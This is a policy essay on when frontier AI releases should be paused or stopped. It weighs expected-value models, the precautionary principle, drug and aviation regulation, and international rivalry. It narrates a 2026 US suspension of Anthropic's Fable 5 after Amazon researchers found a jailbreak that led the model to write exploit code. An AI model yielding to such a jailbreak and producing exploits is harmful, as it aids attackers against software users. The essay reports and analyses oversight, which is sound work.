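Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a developer that may bear less of the harm than society does, or capture more of the gains, and that knows at least as much about the technology as the regulator. They compare taxes, caps and combinations of the two, and find that the policy with the best guaranteed result for society is a hard cap on how far the developer may scale up in each period. The regulator revises the cap as evidence comes in, setting it at the point where it would stop if it controlled the technology itself.

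A developer with worrying private information can still go more slowly than the cap allows. If the risk is enough to slow down a developer that bears only part of the harm, it should worry society even more, so the regulator has no reason to object. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer knows or wants, but it does need its own estimate of the probability that the technology is dangerous, which the model takes as given.

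### What a delay is worth

Decision-makers can usually delay a model instead of releasing it now or abandoning it for good. Suppose the risk is 0.4%, twice society's threshold. Releasing the model now has an expected loss of $2 billion ($2 billion of benefit minus 0.4% of $1 trillion), and abandoning it yields nothing. A delay costs $0.5 billion and allows time for a better test. Assume the test never raises a false alarm.

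| Choice at a risk of 0.4% | Expected benefit | Expected loss from disaster | Cost of delay | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | $2.0bn | $4.0bn | None | −$2.0bn |
| Abandon the model | None | None | None | 0 |
| Delay, then release if a test that catches 80% of dangerous models finds nothing | $2.0bn | $0.8bn | $0.5bn | About $0.7bn |
| Delay, then release if a test that catches 20% of dangerous models finds nothing | $2.0bn | $3.2bn | $0.5bn | −$1.7bn |

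With the better test, the delay is the best option. With the weaker one, a model that passes still has a risk of about 0.32%, which is above the threshold, so society should abandon the model whether or not it passes. Abandoning it at the start would be better because it would save the $0.5 billion cost of the delay. The delay is worth that cost only if the test catches at least about 63% of dangerous models.

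The value of a pause depends on what people learn during it. Before counting the cost of the delay, the 80% test is worth about $1.2 billion to society but only about $0.16 billion to the developer, whose gain comes mostly from avoiding its share of a loss that would also fall on others. A developer that has to pay for the delay itself may reasonably decide not to pause.

Koh and Sanguanmoo distinguish between learning by waiting and learning by doing. Some evidence arrives with time, for example when researchers find a better test or a side effect takes months to show. Other evidence comes only from building or using a more capable system, which is risky when nobody can reverse the step. A pause delays the benefits but keeps open the option of never taking the step. It works best where waiting yields enough evidence.

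What the developer does in the meantime also matters. The model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan, includes an example in which a developer normally gives half its computing power to making models more capable and 5% to safety. By the model's formulas, a 12-month pause has very different effects depending on where the freed computing power goes:

- If all the computing power goes to serving customers, the knowledge gained during the year cuts the later hazard to about 60% of what it would have been.
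- If the developer keeps safety research at its usual level, the hazard falls to about 36%.
- If the half that normally goes to capability research goes to safety research instead, it falls to about 11%.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which uses the same description of safety research, says that a pause in capability work need not freeze all research. But nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety. If safety research is only half as productive as the example assumes, the best of the three pauses leaves about 33% of the hazard instead of 11%. Returns also diminish, since putting all computing power into safety research, 20 times the usual share, makes learning only about 2.7 times as fast.

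Such a pause removes only the danger of taking the next step in development. Existing models stay in use, and the risk from them continues.

### Counting lives lost to delay

The invented benefit of $2 billion leaves out the lives that superintelligence might save, which some people consider the largest loss from stopping. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence could prevent many of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

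In his simplest model, people today have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence reduced everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, their life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, the expected number of years left is (1 − x) × 1,400, which exceeds 40 as long as x is below about 97%.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the same formula would give a limit of about 33%. The formula also compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting for safety research, the best choice is usually to launch at once if the initial risk is low, and often to wait if it is higher, typically for less than ten years.

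In Bostrom's model, very slow safety progress is generally a reason to launch earlier, because waiting achieves little. Very fast progress also favours a short wait, because the risk soon falls. The longest delays are best when progress is between these extremes. If the initial risk is extremely high and safety work barely reduces it, it is best never to launch. The first finding conflicts with the argument, often made by advocates of a pause, that slow progress in safety research is a reason to stop.

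In many cases he prefers to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. That would allow tests on the actual system, but Scher and colleagues hold that training a dangerous model is already too great a risk.

The main objection is that Bostrom counts only people alive today. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a much longer delay to avoid extinction, as Bostrom himself showed in a 2003 paper. A reader on the forum LessWrong worried that people would use *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to justify acceleration, although it was "assuming away almost all moral and practical problems". Bostrom replied that he would not defend the paper's perspective as the correct one, but that it could be part of a more plausible view. The mathematician Olle Häggström goes further in *Full speed ahead*, calling the case for accelerating AI in present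 circumstances "abhorrent".

The argument also applies poorly to most decisions about a single model. A two-month stop causes deaths on this scale only if it delays the cures by about two months. The delay is shorter if the stopped model is one of several similar ones, or if its developer can catch up afterwards. A wrongful stop therefore does the most harm when it is long and worldwide, and often does only modest harm when it affects one release.

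### The precautionary principle

Some people would rather not weigh the two errors when one could be catastrophic, and appeal instead to the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong forms. The Rio Declaration of 1992 gives a weak form, in which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where serious or irreversible damage threatens. The Wingspread Declaration of 1998, from a meeting of scientists, officials and environmental activists, is stronger. It calls for precautionary measures even if some cause-and-effect relationships are not fully established, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

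*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law could, in theory, require precautionary regulation because scientists are uncertain whether AI threatens humanity's existence. It also points out that opponents of regulation cite the same uncertainty as a reason to do nothing.

*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) makes the best-known objection to the strong form, which is that it gives no guidance because every option carries risks. If a possible harm is enough to forbid an action, the principle also forbids regulating and doing nothing. Stopping a frontier model could delay a medical treatment or leave defenders without a tool for finding security flaws, so a strict reading of the principle would prohibit the stop as well as the release.

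Sunstein thinks people find the precautionary principle helpful only because they overlook some of the risks. For example, they feel losses more strongly than missed gains, and they notice dangers that come easily to mind. After the attack on Hugging Face, people can more easily imagine an escaped agent than a patient whom an earlier discovery would have helped.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sets out the replies to Sunstein. Alan Randall argues that Sunstein attacks a version of the precautionary principle that hardly anyone holds. Most versions apply only to severe harms, and the risks of acting and not acting are often far from equal. With asbestos, for instance, regulators who waited for proof allowed much more harm than early action would have caused. A sensible version can also take account of the risks precautions create.

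The reply keeps the principle but makes it depend on the facts of each case. For AI, people disagree about the key fact, which is whether the risks are unequal. Bostrom thinks the cost of delay is enormous, while supporters of a moratorium think the danger of extinction is much larger.

Critics also say that the weak form is empty, since almost everyone agrees that certainty isn't necessary before acting. Daniel Steel answers that it still rules out some ways of deciding. That seems right for frontier AI. Gupta and colleagues propose counting uplift only if it is statistically significant, which comes close to treating a lack of proof as a reason not to act. The weak form would count against that rule, though it wouldn't determine when to stop.

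The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offers a more exact version, based on a rule called maximin: choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In general this is far too cautious. With the invented figures above, the worst outcome of a release is a disaster and the worst outcome of a stop is a missed benefit, so maximin would require a stop even if the risk were one in a trillion. Gardiner therefore limits it to cases that meet four conditions, which frontier AI meets only in part:

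- **Nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence.** This is true of most catastrophic risks from AI.
- **People care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.** This may hold for a slightly better chatbot. It doesn't hold for someone who expects AI to cure their illness.
- **The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.** Extinction or a major pandemic would qualify, but the cautious option must itself be acceptable, which people who fear a rival's AI would deny.
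- **The threat is realistic.** Developers treat help with biological weapons and loss of control as credible enough to test for, though experts disagree about the most extreme outcomes.

The case for maximin is therefore fairly strong when a developer could postpone a modest improvement to avoid a credible risk of mass death, and weaker when the halt would last decades.

### A standard of proof that varies with the stakes

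Drug regulation offers a way to be cautious without always choosing the safest option. When a regulator judges a clinical trial, it can err by approving a drug that doesn't work or by rejecting one that does. The usual rule allows a 2.5% chance of the first error, whatever the disease.

In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the limit that would minimise the total expected harm from both errors for 25 of the most lethal diseases, using data on the burden of disease in the United States. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no good treatment, the best limit was 23.9% to 27.8%, about ten times the usual one. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was 1.2% to 1.5%.

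The usual limit was therefore much too strict for one disease and somewhat too lax for the other, so a single standard of proof can't be right for both. Patients with pancreatic cancer have little to lose from a drug that may not work, but much to lose if the regulator rejects one that does.

The same reasoning applies to the test of a frontier model. Testers can often make a test stricter, so that it catches more dangerous models but also stops more safe ones. In the example with a risk of 0.4%, suppose a stricter setting catches 95% of dangerous models instead of 80%, but also flags 20% of the safe ones:

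- If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the stricter setting is worth about $0.9 billion and the original setting about $0.7 billion.
- If it would cost $500 billion, the stricter setting is worth about $1.0 billion and the original about $1.1 billion.

Halving the possible loss is enough to change which setting is better, so a developer or regulator should demand stronger evidence about help with pandemic weapons than about, say, small-scale fraud, instead of requiring 95% confidence for everything.

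Under the stricter setting, about 98% of the models that fail the test are safe. Most stops can therefore be wrongful even under a well-chosen rule, if dangerous models are rare and a disaster would be very harmful. The number of safe models stopped is not enough to show that the rule is too strict. But a regulator may find such a record hard to defend in public, which would affect its decisions.

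Isakov and colleagues could quantify both errors for drugs from records of how many people each disease harms, which gives their analysis a large advantage over any similar one for AI. Drug regulators can also restrict a risky drug to the patients who stand to benefit from it, whereas the people who gain from a frontier model may not be the ones who bear the risk.

The benefits of AI are also hard to price. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators used aviation's revenues and safety record to work out how much benefit justifies the risk of one death. They doubt this method would work for AI, because company revenue may leave out many of its benefits, such as basic scientific discoveries.

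### If a rival carries on

So far the calculation assumes that a stop removes the danger. If a rival takes the same step, it doesn't. Let q be the probability of disaster if the developer stops. Stopping is then worthwhile only if it lowers the probability by enough:

p − q > B/L

One argument against a company or country stopping alone is that it hands the lead to someone worse. Suppose a developer's release carries a 0.4% risk of disaster. If the developer stops, there is a 60% chance that a less careful rival goes ahead instead, with a risk of 0.8%. The overall risk after stopping is then 0.48%, higher than if the careful developer had gone ahead.

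But in the example, the rival goes ahead only if the careful developer stops. If the rival is just as likely to go ahead either way, the combined risk is about 0.88% when the careful developer releases its model and 0.48% when it doesn't. Stopping still lowers the risk by 0.4 percentage points, twice the reduction needed to justify stopping from society's point of view. So a rival's recklessness is a reason to continue only if continuing restrains the rival or protects people from it.

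A developer can more reasonably cite a rival's model as a reason to go ahead when the danger is misuse than when it is loss of control. If the rival's model is as capable and as poorly protected, a second model may add little risk of misuse, because an attacker can already use the first. With loss of control, each developer that goes ahead adds its own chance of an accident.

Governments make the same argument about each other. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that President Trump has rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. According to the article, similar pressure led Boeing to hide the limitations of the 737 Max as it hurried to catch up with Airbus.

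*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower makes its own discoveries and also learns from the leader. At first, 81% of its progress comes from the leader's work, so it slows down when the leader halts. In Gan's example, the follower then takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. A country with a six-month lead could therefore pause for some months without losing its lead.

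Room for delay is limited, so its timing matters. In the same example, a monthly ceiling on risk reduces the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the total risk worldwide, because it slows the leader mostly at the end, when systems are very capable and the follower can catch up. Rules that spread the delay more evenly give the follower less chance to catch up then. The model also has the follower learning about safety only half as fast as the leader, so the rival is less careful by assumption.

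Better security gives the leader more time by preventing theft, and limits on chip exports do so by slowing the follower's own research. The gap between companies within one country is often smaller than the gap between the two countries in Gan's example. A national rule that binds all these companies would remove their fear of losing to a domestic rival, but not to a foreign one.

The most complete answer is for both countries to stop. In Gan's model, both can then gain from the lower risk, but each is tempted to restart in secret. An agreement to pause holds if inspectors can detect a restart early enough for the other country to respond, and if detection costs less than each country gains from the pause.

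This gets harder as the pause goes on. If the supply of chips keeps growing, a country that cheats can catch up faster after restarting, so the time for the other side to respond falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. In the main example, the agreement stops being worthwhile to both countries after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it means the agreement never works. Matched, verified safety research extends the original 18.9 months to 25.5. A treaty meant to last for decades would need much cheaper monitoring or, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, strict limits on chips.

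Gan presents these figures as illustrations. Several, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The dates are less useful than the general result, which is that a rival weakens the case for a long unilateral stop much more than the case for a short stop or a verified joint one.

### When nobody can estimate the probability

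Sunstein (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making*, proposes balancing costs against benefits instead, which he considers a more principled foundation than precaution. But the calculation needs a value for p, and no one has a reliable one for the worst harms from AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10% for an AI catastrophe, a forecasting group's estimate of 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and the AI Futures Project's estimate of 75%. These figures concern different events and periods, and none of them is the probability that a particular release will cause a disaster.

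The calculation can still settle some cases without agreement on the exact risk. If every credible estimate is below B/L, the developer should go ahead, and if every one is above it, the developer should stop. The calculation fails when the estimates fall on both sides of B/L, which is likely when the evidence is inconclusive.

The middle half of the forecasts of a major human-caused outbreak that Parry and colleagues collected ran from 0.005% to 1%, a range that includes society's hypothetical threshold of 0.2%. Someone who trusts the lower forecasts would release the model, while someone who trusts the higher ones might not, and the formula can't determine which of them is right. An average of the forecasts would mostly reflect who had been asked. The forecasts also cover outbreaks from every human cause, whereas the decision depends on how much risk one model adds.

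The formula is more useful for working out what a developer would have to believe to go ahead. With a benefit of $2 billion and a possible loss of $1 trillion, a developer that goes ahead is in effect claiming that the added risk is below 0.2%. A regulator that stops it is claiming that the risk is higher, or that a delay will teach enough to justify it. Each side can then be asked for its evidence. If neither can support its claim, the side with the burden of proof loses, and the best guide to which side should bear that burden is the size and reversibility of the two errors. A developer can restart a model it stopped wrongly, usually after losing some months, but it can't recall published weights or undo a pandemic.

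## Would a regulator judge better?

On 12 June 2026 the US government stopped a frontier model that had been on sale for three days. Officials had the power to enforce a stop and no financial stake in the model, the combination that critics of self-regulation want. But they had about a day to decide, and the evidence they relied on is still disputed.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer filters, to a small group of trusted organisations. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards.

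Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak, according to Fortune (2026). On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

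Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, issued the order in a letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. He required a government licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026). The order did not cover US citizens, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide use.

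The legal basis is doubtful. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it now needs an export licence. The department has used such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, according to Just Security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises two main problems with using one here:

- Lutnick cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreign nationals in general.
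- Someone who sends Fable a prompt gets back an answer and never sees the model's weights or code, so it is a stretch to say that Anthropic has exported the model.

A Lawfare article published before the letter became public described the legal framework as at least "facially plausible". On 23 June, the company Legion Legaltech sued over the order.

On 26 June the government let a group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It kept the restrictions on Fable, even though that version had more safeguards. Fortune (2026) took this as a sign that officials were still wary of making the technology broadly available, whatever limits Anthropic had added. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day.

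The stop ended after Anthropic added a safeguard and made several commitments. With the government's help, it trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to DW, Anthropic also agreed to look for and fix security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. The reported terms don't specify how well a model must resist jailbreaks.

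### Was there enough evidence to stop it?

Amazon's researchers prompted Fable to find several software flaws, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that all of them could do it.

If that is right, the stop did little to reduce the danger Amazon had demonstrated, because attackers could get the same help elsewhere. But officials could reasonably have worried about what else the jailbreak would unlock. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and a few easy examples could have come from either a small gap in the filters or a large one.

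Most of the reassuring evidence comes from Anthropic. Anthropic gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. After reading it, she told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Anthropic also says the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

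The government has published even less. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a congressional committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. Officials had earlier cited the National Security Agency (NSA)'s review of Amazon's findings as proof, according to The AI Daily Brief, which relays Politico's reporting.

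The two sides still disagree about much of what happened:

| Disputed point | The government's side | Anthropic's side | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did officials first ask for a voluntary withdrawal? | Yes, for hours, and Amodei refused | Officials gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, with no details of the threat | Press accounts rely mostly on unnamed people |
| How serious was the jailbreak? | A threat to national security | A narrow bypass that exposed nothing weaker models couldn't do | Moussouris agreed with Anthropic; the NSA review is not public |
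| Had a China-linked group already used it? | Officials reportedly suspected so | The White House never raised this with the company | None in public |
| Was the order connected to Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon? | No, according to the White House adviser David Sacks | The company called the order a misunderstanding | The letter gave no reasons from which to judge |

The decision to stop had faults that critics of developers would recognize. Nobody had stated in advance what kind of jailbreak would justify a stop. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because they fell below Mythos's level, and that any model at that level would have to go through the government first. The official described this capability threshold only after the stop, and nobody has defined it in measurable terms.

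The government's best defence is a rule-out standard, because it could not rule out a serious hole in the safeguards within a day, and an 18-day stop does much less harm than a major cyberattack. But applying that standard to jailbreaks in general would stop nearly everything, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects. The objection has independent support, since the UK's AI Security Institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, according to Harris and Cho's brief for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

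The government stopped a public release about a day after hearing of a problem, whereas OpenAI's staff let their tests continue after the alert of 27 June. A person close to the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. Anthropic's argument about weaker models may have been correct, but a company with a three-day-old product would probably have made that argument even if it were wrong.

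### When officials have motives too

The administration and Anthropic were already in dispute when the order came. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company asked for exceptions covering fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

In August a federal judge struck down one version of that label. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* reports that she cited the government's own use of Mythos in concluding that its stated security concerns were not earnest. An appeals court upheld another version in September. Neither ruling concerned the export controls. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the June order was aimed at Anthropic or reflected extreme caution about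 national security, and outsiders can't tell without published reasons.

How the dispute ended doesn't show who was right. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the listing. A company in that position would probably have made concessions even if the order was a mistake. In September Lutnick described Anthropic and the government as "in tune together", but the next day a senior Pentagon official posted that the company was still a supply-chain risk.

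Political pressure can also favour continuing development, as Trump's fear of falling behind China and the weakening of New York's RAISE Act suggest. A government that wants its country's companies to beat foreign competitors has a conflict of interest too.

The suspension may also have made developers less open with the government about their models, a risk that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned about. TechCentral reports that the R Street Institute, another think tank, called the order "a standing policy tool" against any company that becomes inconvenient. Kessler seemed to see some advantage in that threat, telling Congress that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's distribution if they ignore the voluntary framework for showing models to the government before release. That gives companies a strong reason to cooperate, but also a reason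 to keep quiet about flaws they haven't fixed.

### The gain-of-function funding pause

The US government had imposed a much slower and more orderly stop in biology. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Scientists may do this to learn, for instance, which mutations would let a bird flu virus spread between mammals. Supporters say such research helps with surveillance and vaccines, while critics fear that an accident could start the pandemic it was meant to prevent. In October 2014, the White House and the Department of Health and Human Services paused new funding for some of this research after safety lapses at federal laboratories, including the possible exposure of dozens of staff to live anthrax.

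The pause covered experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible between mammals through the respiratory route. It did not cover ordinary testing of natural strains. The government asked researchers with existing or private funding to stop but did not require them to, and it had no power over laboratories abroad. Agency heads could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security. Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), later said the pause had halted 21 projects, 10 of which had received exemptions.

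The government used the time to commission a risk and benefit assessment of more than 1,000 pages from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, and a separate ethical analysis. But Gryphon had too little data on laboratory accidents and human error to calculate the absolute risk with any confidence, so it mostly compared the risk of work on enhanced viruses with that of work on natural ones. In 2016 the government's biosecurity advisory board concluded that only a small subset of the research needed extra oversight.

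NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, after 38 months. Under the rule that replaced it, a health department panel reviews proposals before NIH funds them if the work is expected to create, transfer or use enhanced versions of potential pandemic pathogens. Among other things, the panel must consider whether the benefits justify the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question.

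Nobody had established by then how likely a laboratory-made pandemic was. The government had announced at the start that the pause would last until it adopted a new policy, and it ended the pause when it did. The pause in the bill by Sanders and Casar would similarly end once an agency was ready. The delay was somewhat useful because it produced better analysis and a procedure for deciding, but the uncertainty still remains.

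Under the new procedure, the funding agency decided which proposals to send to the panel and made the final funding decision. An agency that exists to promote research was in effect judging when its own research was too dangerous. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the department had not made clear what "reasonably anticipated" meant in the rule, so people could apply it inconsistently. In May 2025 Trump ordered another pause on dangerous gain-of-function work while officials wrote a replacement policy.

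Frontier AI would be harder to pause in this way. The government funded the virology, so it could stop much of it by withholding money, but private investors fund most frontier models. The exemptions are easier to copy. They let the government reconsider individual projects while keeping the general pause, and nearly half the affected projects were exempted.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator can also lose control of the judgement while keeping the legal authority to make it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor at a time. False sensor readings made the software force the nose down repeatedly on two aircraft, which crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

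US law allows the FAA to delegate much of its certification work to employees of the manufacturer, who act on the agency's behalf. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw a Boeing organisation of about 1,500 such people. An international review, led by a former head of the US accident investigation board, concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about the MCAS software to assess independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate. Key FAA staff did not know that Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development.

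The House of Representatives' transportation committee reported in 2020 on how the system had failed. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react to a wrongful MCAS activation within four seconds, but in a 2012 simulator session one of its test pilots took more than ten and considered the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew of this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the employees in these roles who responded said they had felt undue pressure. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts after Boeing objected.

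The FAA's decision on the Boeing 737 MAX after the crash in Indonesia is perhaps the closest parallel to an inconclusive test of an AI model. In December 2018 its staff estimated that, without a fix, a fault in the aircraft's software could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet. The FAA had already told pilots how to respond to the fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second crash came three months later. China, the European Union and several other authorities then grounded the aircraft before the FAA did.

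The FAA kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months. Some of that time was spent on real problems that engineers found during the grounding. But the regulator also had much more to lose from a third crash than from a few more months of delay.

These inquiries examined a failure, so they are a biased sample of the FAA's work. US airlines had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025, and manufacturers' employees did much of the certification throughout that period. Delegation can evidently work when the technology is familiar and the manufacturer reports problems. It worked badly for a new function that the manufacturer had a commercial reason to play down, and a new frontier model is closer to that case. Congress later required manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information and gave the FAA a say in which of their employees may act on its behalf.

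### What regulators have to work with

No AI regulator has anything like the FAA's experience. The best-resourced government testing body is probably the UK's AI Security Institute, which in 2025 reported more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year. Anthropic was earning more than that each day in May 2026, when its revenue was running at about $47 billion a year. The institute can test models before release when developers give it access, but it has no power to stop one.

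The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as technical experts, and the office had many duties besides testing frontier models. The Commission sought outside help with evaluations through a tender worth about €9 million. The right to demand a model's weights is of limited use without people who can evaluate the model, though contractors could supply some of that expertise.

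In the United States, Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 for the institute that became CAISI. Kessler's bureau can enforce a stop but relies on CAISI to assess the risk. The bureau has asked to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, according to S&P Global. That money would cover all export controls. A Republican member of the committee asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of funding more enforcement.

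Besides having enough expert staff, a regulator has to get their expertise to the people who decide. Anthropic says that before Fable's release, it worked with the US government, the British institute and others to attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. A person close to the company told Axios that it had also notified the government of the launch date several times and heard no objection. Yet officials stopped the model within days because of a report from another company. Kessler told Congress that, unlike a licence application, the order did not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. A review by several departments would have taken longer, but someone involved might have asked whether weaker models could do what the report described.

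After the suspension, Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, as well as technical staff and computing power. This should make the tests better, but it would also make the testers partly dependent on the developer. The FAA depended on Boeing in a similar way, and over time such dependence can lead a regulator to see problems as the company does. Regulators could reduce this risk by paying for their own computing power and choosing their own tests, as they partly do already.

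### Blame and the two errors

If officials approve a model and it helps someone kill thousands of people, journalists and legislators will ask who approved it. If they delay a safe model and a treatment arrives a year late, most of the patients who die in the meantime will not know it could have come sooner. Officials who want to keep their jobs therefore have a reason to delay too much, even when they care equally about both errors.

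The bias is probably strongest before release. When Fable became unavailable, its users noticed at once. A British MP said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it, and politicians in several countries complained about their dependence on Washington. Nobody would have complained this way about an unreleased model, so a regulator that approves models before release would face less pressure to admit a wrongful stop than the Commerce Department did in June.

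Industry pressure works against this bias, as the FAA's conduct before the second crash suggests, but the two don't necessarily cancel out. The same agency can be too lenient while a company is lobbying it and too strict after an accident, and neither pressure has much to do with the evidence about a particular product.

### What a regulator can do that a developer can't

Regulators still have advantages that better self-regulation would not provide. They don't earn more when a model goes on sale. Their other incentives may be bad, but they differ from a developer's, so the two are less likely to make the same mistake. The FAA lost much of this benefit when it delegated safety judgments back to Boeing employees.

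A regulator with access to every company's models can also compare them, including those not yet released. Anthropic could compare Fable only with rival models already on sale. A regulator could check whether one developer's test had missed something that another's had caught, and could stop the most optimistic company from deciding for everyone. The Commerce Department restricted one company's models but published no comparison with the others.

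Finally, a government can claim to act for the people who would bear the risk, including those who never use the product. Voters can remove it, courts can review what it does, and legislators can question its officials, as they questioned Kessler. That claim is weaker when officials act in secret. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government increasingly carries out major policies through private letters to individual companies instead of transparent rules that apply equally to everyone. Anthropic's position is close to his. It believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law, with technical evidence that the company and others can examine.

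## Which arrangements divide the decision?

Several plans from 2026 let companies build frontier models but give someone outside the company the power to stop them. The plans differ in how strong the evidence must be before the outsider can act. When a model's tests are inconclusive, that threshold usually matters more than who the outsider is.

### A government power to block releases

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which people need but which can kill many of them if badly designed. He wants a qualified third party to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that presented "unacceptable risks". The testers could work for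 an agency like the FAA or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the legislative framework that the company published with the essay, sets the threshold at "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". The rules would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

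Amodei doesn't attach a probability to "unacceptable", and he gives a reason for avoiding rigid rules. He says Anthropic has learned from its own policy that requirements that hardly matter can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks aren't covered. Such mistakes would be harder for Congress to fix in a law than for a company to fix in its own policy.

The loose wording would let officials stop a model because of doubt alone, if they considered the doubt serious enough. They could also act for political reasons, so Amodei would limit the power to the four risks and add protections against favouritism. A release would still go ahead unless officials blocked it.

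### The draft bill

In October, Politico reported that Anthropic was showing legislators a draft bill with a much narrower trigger. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model's release or use only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The process has four steps:

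1. Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, periodically assess the developer and its models.
2. If they find an imminent risk of this kind, they tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
3. If the department agrees, it can ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.
4. The judge decides.

Under the draft bill, the department could not suspend the model itself, even if it determined that the risk was imminent, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. No other federal body could halt development, release or internal use either.

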